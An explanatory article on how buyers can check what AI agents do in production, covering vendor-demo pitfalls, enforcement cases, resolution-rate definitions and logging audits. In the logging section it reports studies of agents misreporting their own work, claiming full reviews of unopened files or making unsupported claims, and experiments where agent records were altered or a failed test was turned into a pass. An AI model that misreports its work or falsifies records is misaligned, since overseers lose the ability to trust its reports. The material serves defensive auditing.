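# Verifying How AI Agents Behave in Production, Beyond Vendor Demonstrations

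## What a vendor demonstration leaves unproved

Verifying an AI agent's behavior in production means using sources other than the vendor's demonstration to find out what the agent does with real customers, data and tools. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. Companies use agents to answer customers, make sales calls and write code. A buyer often first sees an agent in a demonstration, which may be a video, a shared screen on a sales call, or a short trial on requests the vendor has prepared.

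A run is one task from request to end state, including every message, tool call and result along the way. A tool call is an instruction the agent sends to another program, such as the payment system. Production traffic is the real requests an agent handles in ordinary use, as opposed to test or demonstration inputs. The population is the full set of runs about which somebody wants to draw a conclusion, such as all runs in March. A demonstration consists of a few runs that the vendor picked, but the buyer wants to know how the agent behaves across the population.

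A hypothetical retailer wants a refund agent to handle 200,000 customer conversations a month. The vendor claims that the agent resolves 70% of them without a human and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 end in a wrong refund.

If the vendor shows the retailer twenty conversations and all twenty end correctly, the agent could still be ten times worse than claimed. An agent that gives a wrong refund in 1 conversation in 100 would have about an 82% chance of getting through twenty without an error (0.99^20), yet at the retailer's volume it would produce about 2,000 wrong refunds a month. The 82% also assumes that the vendor drew the conversations at random from production traffic, but vendors usually choose which ones to show.

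### Why agents are harder to judge than ordinary software

One successful run of an agent is much weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a payroll program. A payroll program given the same hours and tax table twice will print the same payslip twice, so one correct payslip is decent evidence about the next one of the same kind.

An agent's output varies between runs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same complaint about the same parcel can lead to a refund in one run and a request for a photograph in another. A vendor can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is by recording several attempts and showing only a successful one. If the agent handles a request correctly 60% of the time, a vendor who records five attempts has a 99% chance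 of getting at least one success.

An agent's actions also depend on information outside the model, such as the current contents of the order database, payment system and returns policy. A demonstration account probably has one order, delivered on time and paid for with a working card. Real accounts have split shipments, expired gift cards and refunds that a colleague issued the day before, and the same model can handle these badly even if it handled the demonstration account well.

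The model behind an agent can also change without notice. Many vendors build their agents on a model that another company hosts, and either company can alter its part without the buyer installing anything, while the product's name, price and web page stay the same. Even a faultless demonstration is therefore evidence only about the version demonstrated, which may not be the version the buyer later uses.

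These properties would cause trouble even if the vendor were scrupulous. The vendor's choices about what to show add three more gaps between demonstration and use, which call for different checks. The vendor may choose the inputs, set up the system specially, or arrange favorable conditions around it.

### Chosen inputs

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to watch live footage and talk about it. Google had actually used still frames and typed prompts, as Fortune (2023) noted, citing Bloomberg. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account, includes some of those prompts. Given a photograph of a closed hand, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It identified rock, paper, scissors once Chen had put three hand positions into a single prompt and hinted that it was a game.

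Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a Fortune conference that the Gemini demonstration video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real and Google had disclosed that it shortened parts. Even if so, an audience that sees only authentic outputs does not learn which prompts failed or how much help the successful ones contained. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, later asked whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's responses to voice and video and their speed. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google unlisted the standalone video, which stayed viewable beside the explanatory blog post, and that the Division did not rule on the merits.

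Demonstrations of an agent tend to leave out the inputs nobody scripted. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged this problem with a telephone agent that Air AI sold to small businesses along with coaching and resale licenses. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI advertised that the agent could hold 10- to 40-minute phone conversations, act on its own across more than 5,000 applications, and do a full-time employee's entire job without training or management. The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address, and that buyers had to write out an answer to every potential question before it worked at all.

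One license holder in the complaint ran a test by trying to build an agent for a building company that could answer questions about a few housing floor plans and book follow-up meetings. Over several months he worked around one fault after another: the agent read aloud parts of the script not meant for callers, hung up on people moments after they answered, and garbled basic details. It still would not keep to the script, and it made up answers to questions for which he had supplied none. He never showed it to the building company. These are allegations, and the case settled before trial. He ran the test after he had paid for the license, and the FTC put the price of licenses at $25,000 to $100,000.

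### Special configuration and hidden human help

A vendor can also demonstrate something other than what it sells. It might use a larger model than the one in the contract, or instructions tuned by hand for the prospective customer. Or people might do part of the work out of sight.

Presto Automation, a California restaurant technology company, is the best-documented example of hidden human help. Its product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, looked into Presto's statements about the product, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how it worked. Speech recognition software turned a customer's spoken order into text, which appeared in front of a worker off site, in the Philippines or India for example. That worker entered the order into the ordering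 system, and software then converted the confirmation to audio for the customer. In the original version of Presto's own technology, which it began to deploy in September 2022, people entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto piloted from June 2023, they entered about 70%.

Over much of the same period, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Late that year, when the SEC was already investigating, Presto disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and reached 95% only at certain locations.

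Somebody standing in one of those restaurants could have watched a hundred orders and seen nothing odd. The staff really were not stepping in.

A vendor may not know how well its own product works without human help. Until September 2022, every deployed Presto Voice unit ran on another supplier's technology. Presto published that supplier's completion rates without verifying them, and the SEC found that it lacked a detailed understanding of how much human involvement the supplier's performance required. The SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from further violations but imposed no fine, taking into account the company's financial condition and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

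Even if an order is right, a buyer has reason to care whether a person or the software entered it. The measured accuracy depends on the people as well as the software, so it can fall when the vendor cuts staff or when traffic exceeds what they can handle. A price that depends on cheap labor may not last, and customers' words reach workers whom the buyer has never heard of. For the refund agent, replies that slow down whenever a distant office would be short of staff might be a sign of hidden help, though an overloaded server can look much the same. A contract term that requires the vendor to log every human action, wherever the person works, is a better safeguard.

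### Friendly conditions

A vendor can demonstrate the right system on representative requests and still make the surroundings easy. Tesla did this in a video of October 2016, which Elon Musk promoted as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, described how the video was made when he testified under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2023), the car was not driving itself with technology Tesla had deployed, and the system could not yet do some of what viewers saw, such as stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one. Tech Newsday's *Tesla engineer says self-driving video was staged*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that Tesla had mapped a predetermined route in 3D and repeated the run, and that test drivers intervened several times.

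The film used both a special configuration and favorable conditions, and real cases often combine the two. The conditions alone would have been enough to mislead viewers. A car that completes one mapped route on the best of several attempts gives little information about how it would do on its first attempt at an unmapped route.

The vendor demonstrates the refund agent in a sandbox, a copy of the retailer's systems in which no money moves. The payment service never times out. The customers, usually the vendor's staff, give their order numbers correctly and in one message, and nobody tries to talk the agent into a second refund. A sandbox is a sensible place to begin testing, but because it leaves out these problems, the agent's error rate there is not a reliable estimate of its error rate in production.

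### What US enforcement has reached

Regulators partly police these gaps, mostly by treating false impressions as false advertising. In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. The law firm Benesch describes two of the early targets as a company that sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers, and Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

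Another law firm, DLA Piper, counts the FTC's "AI-washing" cases, which concern exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (DLA Piper, 2025) lists Air AI as the twelfth since 2024, and perhaps the first consumer protection action anywhere over the marketing of agentic AI. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (DLA Piper, 2026) lists the thirteenth, from May 2026. The FTC alleged that Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold advertisers an AI tool that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices, when no such tool existed and the firms were reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August, for a total of $930,000. Seven of the last eight cases on DLA Piper's list involve claims made to other businesses, so the agency's concern extends to corporate buyers.

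Also in August 2026, Nair (2026) concluded in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* that the agency had not acted on the conduct of deployed agents, based on at least 13 cases. That figure matches DLA Piper's. The argument is weaker than it looks because a list of marketing cases would not include cases about agent conduct. The total is also uncertain, since Fleischaker (2026) reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025 alone, which does not fit DLA Piper's numbering.

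Still, the conclusion seems right as of August 2026 if one looks beyond the list. The FTC came closest to regulating what a product does when its original order against Rytr barred the company from offering any service for generating reviews, but it set that order aside in December 2025. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the resulting policy as dual, with less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement over false statements about them. The FTC did open an inquiry in September 2025 into companion chatbots already in use, but under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

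In the marketing cases, an agent's behavior serves as evidence that a claim was false, which is why the Air AI complaint mentions made-up answers. A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 takes the same approach. According to DiResta's summary, wrong outputs do not necessarily break the law by themselves, but misrepresenting how likely they are can be deception. On that reading, the refund agent's vendor takes a greater legal risk by claiming "fewer than 1 in 1,000" than a vendor that promises nothing specific. Any single wrong refund carries little or no risk under this particular law.

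Enforcement also does little for a buyer who has already paid. The FTC alleged that Air AI's customers lost roughly $19 million. The settlement it announced in March 2026 included a proposed judgment of $18 million, but the operators could not pay that and were to hand over $50,000.

### Questions for better evidence

The buyer therefore has to collect evidence directly, using a different method for each question. Restating the vendor's claim as a defined rate settles what the vendor has promised. Comparing complete records with the system of record (the database, such as the payment ledger, that holds what really happened) establishes what the agent did. A sampling audit, in which a person or model grades randomly drawn production runs, estimates how often the agent fails. Shadow deployment, which feeds live traffic to the agent but blocks its outputs from taking effect, shows what the agent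 would do before it can do any damage. Replaying recorded requests on a new version shows what an update changes. Technical identity checks address whether the system now answering customers is the one that somebody tested. Outside reports and certificates, including SOC 2 (the accounting profession's examination of a service company's controls), can establish what a third party examined, but how far to rely on them depends on who paid that party and what it could see. Regulators can compel some disclosures that a buyer cannot.

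## Turning a vendor's claims into measurable ones

The refund agent's vendor claims a 70% resolution rate and a wrong-refund rate of 1 in 1,000, but nobody can test either claim yet. The retailer and the vendor could look at the same month of runs and disagree in good faith about whether a customer who gave up counts as resolved, or whether refusing a refund the customer was owed counts as a wrong refund.

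A testable claim specifies which events count, the total they are measured against, any exclusions, the time period, how severity is taken into account, who decides, and what result would refute the claim. The retailer might fill these in as follows.

| | Resolution claim | Wrong-refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | The agent settles the request as the returns policy requires, no person does any of the work, and the customer does not contact the retailer about the same order within 7 days | The agent pays a refund the policy does not allow, pays the wrong amount, or refuses a refund the policy requires |
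| Denominator | Every conversation a customer opens with the agent | The same, plus a second rate per refund requested |
| Exclusions | Spam and staff tests only | Spam and staff tests only |
| Period | A calendar month, closed 7 days after it ends | A calendar month |
| Severity | None: each conversation counts once | Under $50, $50 to $500, and over $500, with a limit for each |
| Who decides | The retailer's reviewers, using order and payment records; a named outsider settles disputes | The same |
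| Refuted if | The rate in an agreed random sample is below 70% by more than chance would explain | The sampled rate is above 1 in 1,000 by more than chance would explain, or more than five errors over $500 turn up in a month |

Some of these entries are debatable. A customer whom the agent correctly refuses is quite likely to write again, and the 7-day rule would then count the refusal as a failure, so the vendor could fairly ask for an exception. Wrong refusals belong in the second column because an agent that refused every request would never pay a wrong refund. The last row also depends on how often the graders make mistakes and on the sample size. It takes about 3,000 random runs without an error to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000".

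### From 70 conversations to 45

Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 70 never reach a human. The vendor's 70% is true in that sense. But 15 of those 70 customers gave up and another 10 came back within a week with the same problem, so the agent resolved 45.

At the retailer's volume, the vendor would report 140,000 resolutions a month when the agent had achieved 90,000. The other 50,000 conversations count as resolved because no employee had to handle them at the time. The 70% figure is usually called a containment rate. It is a partial measure of staff workload, but even for that purpose it overstates the agent's contribution if returning customers end up on the phone.

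The chat log alone doesn't clearly separate satisfied customers from those who gave up, since both stop typing. Counting only customers who write "thanks, that worked" would be unfair to the vendor, because many people just close the window once their problem is solved. Vendors therefore have to decide how to interpret silence, and they do it in different ways.

### How vendors count a resolution

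Intercom sells a customer service agent called Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page in Intercom's documentation, defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer either confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an assumed resolution. It includes frustrated customers who leave, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to a person. For companies that run Fin on another firm's help desk, Intercom assumes a resolution after the customer has been silent for 24 hours, according to Fin's pricing page.

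Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. It also doesn't count a conversation in which Fin asked a clarifying question and got no reply. Under these rules, the retailer's 15 customers who gave up would count as resolved only if the agent's last message was an answer rather than a question. The 10 who came back would still count if they started a new chat or phoned instead of reopening the old one. The same 100 conversations could therefore produce any rate from 45% to 70%.

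The bill also includes charges that the resolution rate leaves out. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a handoff to a person. According to Sher's page, there is no charge if a customer asks for a human at any point, but the page later gives an exception. If the client has told Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation resolved and charges for it. Intercom's presenters also got the rules wrong at an event, where they told customers that a reply from the client's staff would prevent the charge. The company corrected this on its forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, replying to a customer, bosbeest, who wanted it to improve the way it assumes resolutions.

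Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. Zendesk calls the conversation "verified" if the model judges that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, and "contained" otherwise. It bills only for verified resolutions. This is a stricter test than treating a customer's silence as a resolution, but the model evaluates only the text of the conversation, so its judgment doesn't show whether a promised refund arrived.

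Zendesk also changed its headline rate in May 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives both formulas. The old one divided verified resolutions by all conversations, and the new one adds contained resolutions to the numerator. If 100 conversations consist of 5 with only small talk, 25 that went to a human, 25 contained and 45 verified, the old rate is 45% and the new rate is 70%. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise, and its dashboard shows verified and contained resolutions separately. However, it gave four days' notice and applied the new definitions to as much as two years of past conversations. As a result, a client will see no jump on the dashboard but may see a large one when comparing it with a report saved last year.

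Zendesk's marketing article *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* criticizes platforms that log a resolution after a short fixed time whether or not the customer got help. Some platforms do work roughly like that, including SparrowDesk. It waits 24 hours, and the only reasons it lists for not counting a resolution are a follow-up question within that time and a handoff to a human. If the customer writes back on the third day, the conversation apparently still counts as resolved.

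These definitions affect the price. If the refund agent's vendor charged $0.99 for each of 140,000 contained conversations, the monthly bill would be $138,600, or $1.54 for each of the 90,000 that the agent resolved.

### Denominators, exclusions and averages

A vendor can improve a rate without improving the agent by excluding cases from the denominator. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations reached a human, and 20 of those concerned damaged goods. If the vendor then decides that damaged goods were out of scope, the containment rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). Some exclusions, such as spam, are reasonable. But the retailer should count conversations in its own help desk and check that the resolved, unresolved and excluded ones add up to that total. If the excluded share grows from month to month, or the vendor supplies percentages without the counts behind them, the retailer should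 look at individual exclusions.

Denominators can also be too large. Most of the 200,000 conversations may be questions about where a parcel is, which give the agent no chance to pay a wrong refund. If customers request 40,000 refunds and the agent gets 180 of them wrong, the error rate is 0.9 per 1,000 conversations, just within the rate the vendor claims, but 4.5 per 1,000 refund requests. The vendor may also report two resolutions of one problem if a customer has to return in a new conversation before the agent helps.

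Even if both sides agree on the denominator, an overall error rate can hide rare, expensive failures. If all 180 errors were $20 overpayments, they would cost the retailer $3,600. If 170 were $20 overpayments and ten were $2,000 refunds to fraudsters, the error rate would be the same but the cost would be $23,400. The table therefore sets a separate limit for errors over $500. The retailer should also ask for the error rate by type of order and payment, because nearly perfect results on card payments can mask a serious fault with gift cards.

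### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

One of the first enforcement cases over an error rate for generative AI centered on an undefined severity scale. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, announced in August of that year that it had generated more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Pieces said it guaranteed this rate in its contracts.

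The announcement did not define "severe". It credited the low rate partly to human supervision but did not specify whether errors caught by a supervisor counted. It also compared the rate with studies that found serious factual errors in up to 10% of patients' medical records, although a whole record has far more room for error than one summary.

By the time Texas investigated, Pieces was advertising a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the 0.1% it claimed in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%. The two limits are the same, so a hospital could not tell from the figures how "critical" differed from "severe". A million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe errors under the 2023 claim, but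 no more than 10 under the later one. To support the later claim with a random sample, somebody would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. The investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement doesn't give a corrected hallucination rate or explain how investigators reached their conclusion. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right.

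Pieces paid nothing, but accepted obligations for five years. The terms, quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), require Pieces to disclose what any metric in its marketing means and how it calculated the number, or else to retain an independent auditor. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) adds that Pieces must give customers documentation of known risks and whatever they reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". It suggests that other businesses use the terms as questions when they vet AI vendors. If a hospital had asked Pieces those questions in 2023, it would have learned before signing what "severe" meant, or that Pieces would not define it.

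### Workado and the 98% detector

The FTC's case against Workado was about an accuracy figure that was probably correct for a different use. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for its AI Content Detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway developed the model Workado used, for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic tests, but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado ran no tests of its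 own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly, so the 74.5% figure depends on what share of them an AI wrote. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have labeled about 96% of the human texts correctly. Its accuracy would then be about 92% on a batch that was 90% human, and about 57% on a batch that was 90% AI-written. A seller could pick whichever mixture looked best. For the same reason, the refund agent's vendor should report wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. Overall accuracy is easy to confuse with the detection rate for AI text. An FTC press release called the 53% an "accuracy rate", although in the complaint it is the share of AI-written text that the model caught.

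Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, records of how it separated training and test data, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use, and its statistical analyses. It must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints.

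Customers may not see any of this evidence. The proposed order would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The final order dropped this requirement, though it still refers by title to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence for any claim.

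### Rights to settle before signing

The FTC's order did not give Workado's customers access to the company's test records, but a buyer can ask for such records by contract. The retailer could copy the FTC's list of records into its request to vendors. The most useful item on the list is probably the evidence that contradicts the vendor's claims. These records cover only the vendor's past tests, so the retailer needs further rights to check the agent on the retailer's own traffic. It has the most leverage to get those rights before it signs.

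- The vendor provides the record of every run, including the ones it excludes from its rates. Intercom already lets clients look up the conversations behind each charge, and Zendesk (2026) added a table of them in May. Those lists cover what the vendor counted as a success, and the retailer needs the rest too.

- The retailer draws its own random samples, and the vendor doesn't learn in advance which runs it will examine.

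- The vendor gives notice, say 30 days, before it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the way it calculates a rate. It keeps reporting the contract's original rate for as long as the contract lasts, whatever its dashboard shows.

- The retailer may run the agent in shadow before launch and again after a major change. The contract should set a price for this, since a vendor that charges per resolution has no obvious way to bill for outputs that never reach a customer.

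- The vendor reports serious failures within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. This should include failures at other clients that use the same version, with those clients' names removed.

- The retailer may share what it finds with auditors, regulators and other buyers. Some software licenses forbid customers to publish test results without permission, so the retailer's lawyers should look for such a term and strike it out. The vendor may reasonably want time to fix a security hole first, or want customers' personal data removed, and the contract can allow for both without giving it a veto.

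A small retailer on a vendor's standard terms may not get all six. Access to the run records is the most important one to insist on, because without it the retailer cannot sample runs or check the vendor's exclusions.

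## Obtaining a complete record of what the agent did

The retailer has to specify what each record contains. If the contract promises only "the record of every run", the vendor can deliver a folder of chat transcripts that don't show how much money moved. The retailer also needs a way to find out whether any records are missing or false.

### What a usable run record holds

For one refund conversation, the record should contain:

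- the inputs, meaning the customer's messages and photographs and any order data or documents that the software retrieved for the agent
- the system instructions, the standing text that gives the model the returns policy and tells it how to behave
- identifiers for the model and for the version of the agent, its instructions and its tools
- every tool call with its arguments (such as the order number, amount and destination card) and the result, including failed calls and retries
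- every human intervention, with the person's name or staff number
- the final state, such as a refund paid, a request refused or a handoff to staff
- a timestamp for each of these events

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a log mentions an action and whether it keeps enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action. A log that shows a call to the payment tool but omits the amount meets only the first condition. The paper also proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if the refund agent's log leaves out the destination card, the retailer cannot check that refunds go back to the card the customer paid with.

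The record should include failed attempts because they affect how a reviewer interprets later actions. For example, if refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, a $480 refund looks ordinary unless the log also shows that the agent first tried $520, hit the limit and lowered the amount.

Approvals need a record that the agent does not write. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's chat interface logs a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has none on file for that email. The confirmation shows that the interface registered a click, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the email broke the firm's policy. The retailer should likewise keep managers' approvals in its own system, each tied to one order and one amount.

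Common monitoring tools may leave out much of this unless somebody turns it on. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes tool arguments and results optional, and specifies that instructions, inputs and outputs should not be recorded by default because they are sensitive and often large. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded. This is useful because the two can differ, but a field that the vendor fills in does not prove which model ran. A vendor could follow both documents fully and still give the retailer nothing it could audit, so the contract should list the required fields by name.

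### Four places to capture it

| Capture point | Who controls it | What it can miss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The model | Any step the model leaves out | It can describe work the agent never did |
| The vendor's platform | The vendor | Rejected calls, optional fields, actions outside the platform | The vendor's software or staff can drop, change or invent entries |
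| A gateway, through which tool calls must pass | The retailer | Calls by another route, and whatever happens after it forwards a call | It faithfully records a false input |
| The systems the agent acts on | The retailer or its payment provider | Conversations, reasons and refusals | It can attribute a person's action to the agent if they share an account |

The agent's own report is the weakest of these. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report was misleading, because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Reports from real use look somewhat better, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026),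 in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found that 37% of 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Refund agents do shorter and simpler work, so these rates may not carry over, but an agent's statement that it issued a refund is still not evidence that it did.

The vendor's platform logs what its software did, but the log can accidentally miss entries. In 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without recording this in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this could happen by chance, and Microsoft fixed the problem but did not plan to tell customers that their past logs might be incomplete.

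Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, didn't log some administrative changes. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of change that Microsoft documented as logged but that left no entry, including publishing a new version of an agent and switching off the log of its conversations. Microsoft reproduced the fault and fixed it by October 2025. By November two of the four had stopped appearing reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce that problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and so benefits from such findings, but any buyer can repeat its test by making a series of known changes, waiting a day, and looking for each one in the log.

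A vendor may also fail to produce a record that is needed in a dispute. After a fatal crash in 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data showing what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car in 2024 and found confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it moments after the crash. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy", and the judge did not find enough evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose. The plaintiffs got the data only because the police had kept the car's computer. The retailer would have no second copy unless it arranged for one, so it should have the logs delivered daily rather than rely on asking for them later.

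A gateway gives the retailer its own copy of the record. The refund agent cannot pay anyone without reaching the retailer's payment system, so the retailer can require every call to pass through a program that logs it first. This adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording an action before it runs. The gateway should sit as close to the payment system as possible. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) notes that a run's history holds only the text the agent sent and the result that came back, and that software in between can change a command before it executes.

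The payment ledger is the best evidence of what money moved, but it doesn't show the reason for a refund or which customers the agent wrongly turned away.

### A second record outside the agent

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes how to record an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle's cloud division, use the example of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Three programs record what it does. The first wraps each of the agent's tools and logs every request and response. The second logs every shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, before it runs. The third logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but cannot change them.

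After each run, a script compares the three outside logs with the agent's own account. A step that appears only in the agent's account may be a fabrication, and a step that appears only in the logs is one the agent did not report. For steps that appear in both, the script checks that the tool and inputs match. The input check addresses an error from the researchers' own deployment, in which the agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. The script then produces a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1 and separate rates for fabricated and hidden calls.

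Vispute and Kadam report no measurements of how well their design works. So far they give only a rough estimate of storage needs, though they plan to publish average scores and the types of mismatch. The design protects the logs from the agent but not from whoever sets up the machine, so a vendor that runs all three programs can leave one out. The single score could also mislead, because one hidden $2,000 refund among a hundred accurately reported calls would barely lower it.

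*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on five coding agents. The researchers logged everything that passed between each agent's software and the underlying model, every process the software started and every file it changed. They then altered copies of the software's own records by removing, rewriting or inventing one item in each. In the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs. Comparing each record with the outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

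The check for omissions found some that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had lost tool calls from its records on 19 of 28 runs, though all 19 records looked complete. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with another record. In an earlier set of records, the best of three AI models detected 49% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by vote, detected 37% of the altered records.

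Dai and colleagues did some tuning before the comparison stopped raising false alarms. On an earlier batch, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records even with the exemptions they had named in advance, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how some of the software handled its final output. A retailer setting up such a comparison can expect many meaningless mismatches in the first month. The researchers also tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest.

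One experiment helps show where to put the second record. Researchers made an agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the model received a false result, and both the software's record and the log of model traffic repeated it. The log of processes revealed the failure in all 11 of these runs because it included the failure code returned by the test program. Similarly, the refund agent's software could report a payment to the model as successful when the payment system had rejected it. Even a perfect record of the conversation would repeat that error, and only the payment system's own record would reveal it.

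### The 300 missing runs

Suppose the payment ledger shows that the agent issued 41,200 refunds in March, but the vendor's logs show only 40,900. If each run issues at most one refund, the logs are missing at least 300 runs.

The retailer should examine the 300 missing runs before it samples anything else. A sample drawn from the logs cannot include them, and they are unlikely to be typical. A crash or timeout can both cause a wrong refund and interrupt the logging, and a vendor that wanted to hide its worst runs would delete those. The missing runs could also be enough to disprove the vendor's claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 conversations, which allows fewer than 200 in 200,000. If all 300 ended in wrong refunds, the rate would be 1.5 in 1,000 even if no other run did. At ten minutes each, one person could check all 300 against the order records in 50 hours.

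Comparing totals is only the beginning, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the logs also contain 150 refunds that never reached the ledger, then 450 refunds in the ledger have no log. The retailer therefore has to match individual refunds by reference number, order and amount, and do it both ways:

- From ledger to log, it takes each payment and looks for the run that produced it. This finds missing runs. It also finds duplicate payments, such as when the agent's software retried after a timeout and the customer received the money twice.
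- From log to ledger, it takes each refund in the logs and looks for the payment. This finds customers whom the agent told to expect money that never came.

Financial auditors call these tests completeness and occurrence, and Zhao and colleagues apply both to agents. The agent also needs an account that nobody else uses, as their example shows. A mail server recorded four emails from an agent's account, and the agent's log recorded three. People could send from the same account, so nobody could establish whether the agent had sent the fourth. Zhao and colleagues would call that email "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the question. The retailer should do the same with refunds it cannot trace, and report them separately instead of counting them as correct or dropping them.

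The pattern of the gaps can help explain them. If 280 of the 300 fall within one two-hour outage, lost logs are a likely explanation, though the refunds still need checking. Refunds made around midnight on the last day of the month may be in April's log. Gaps concentrated among large refunds, or among customers who later complained, would be much more worrying.

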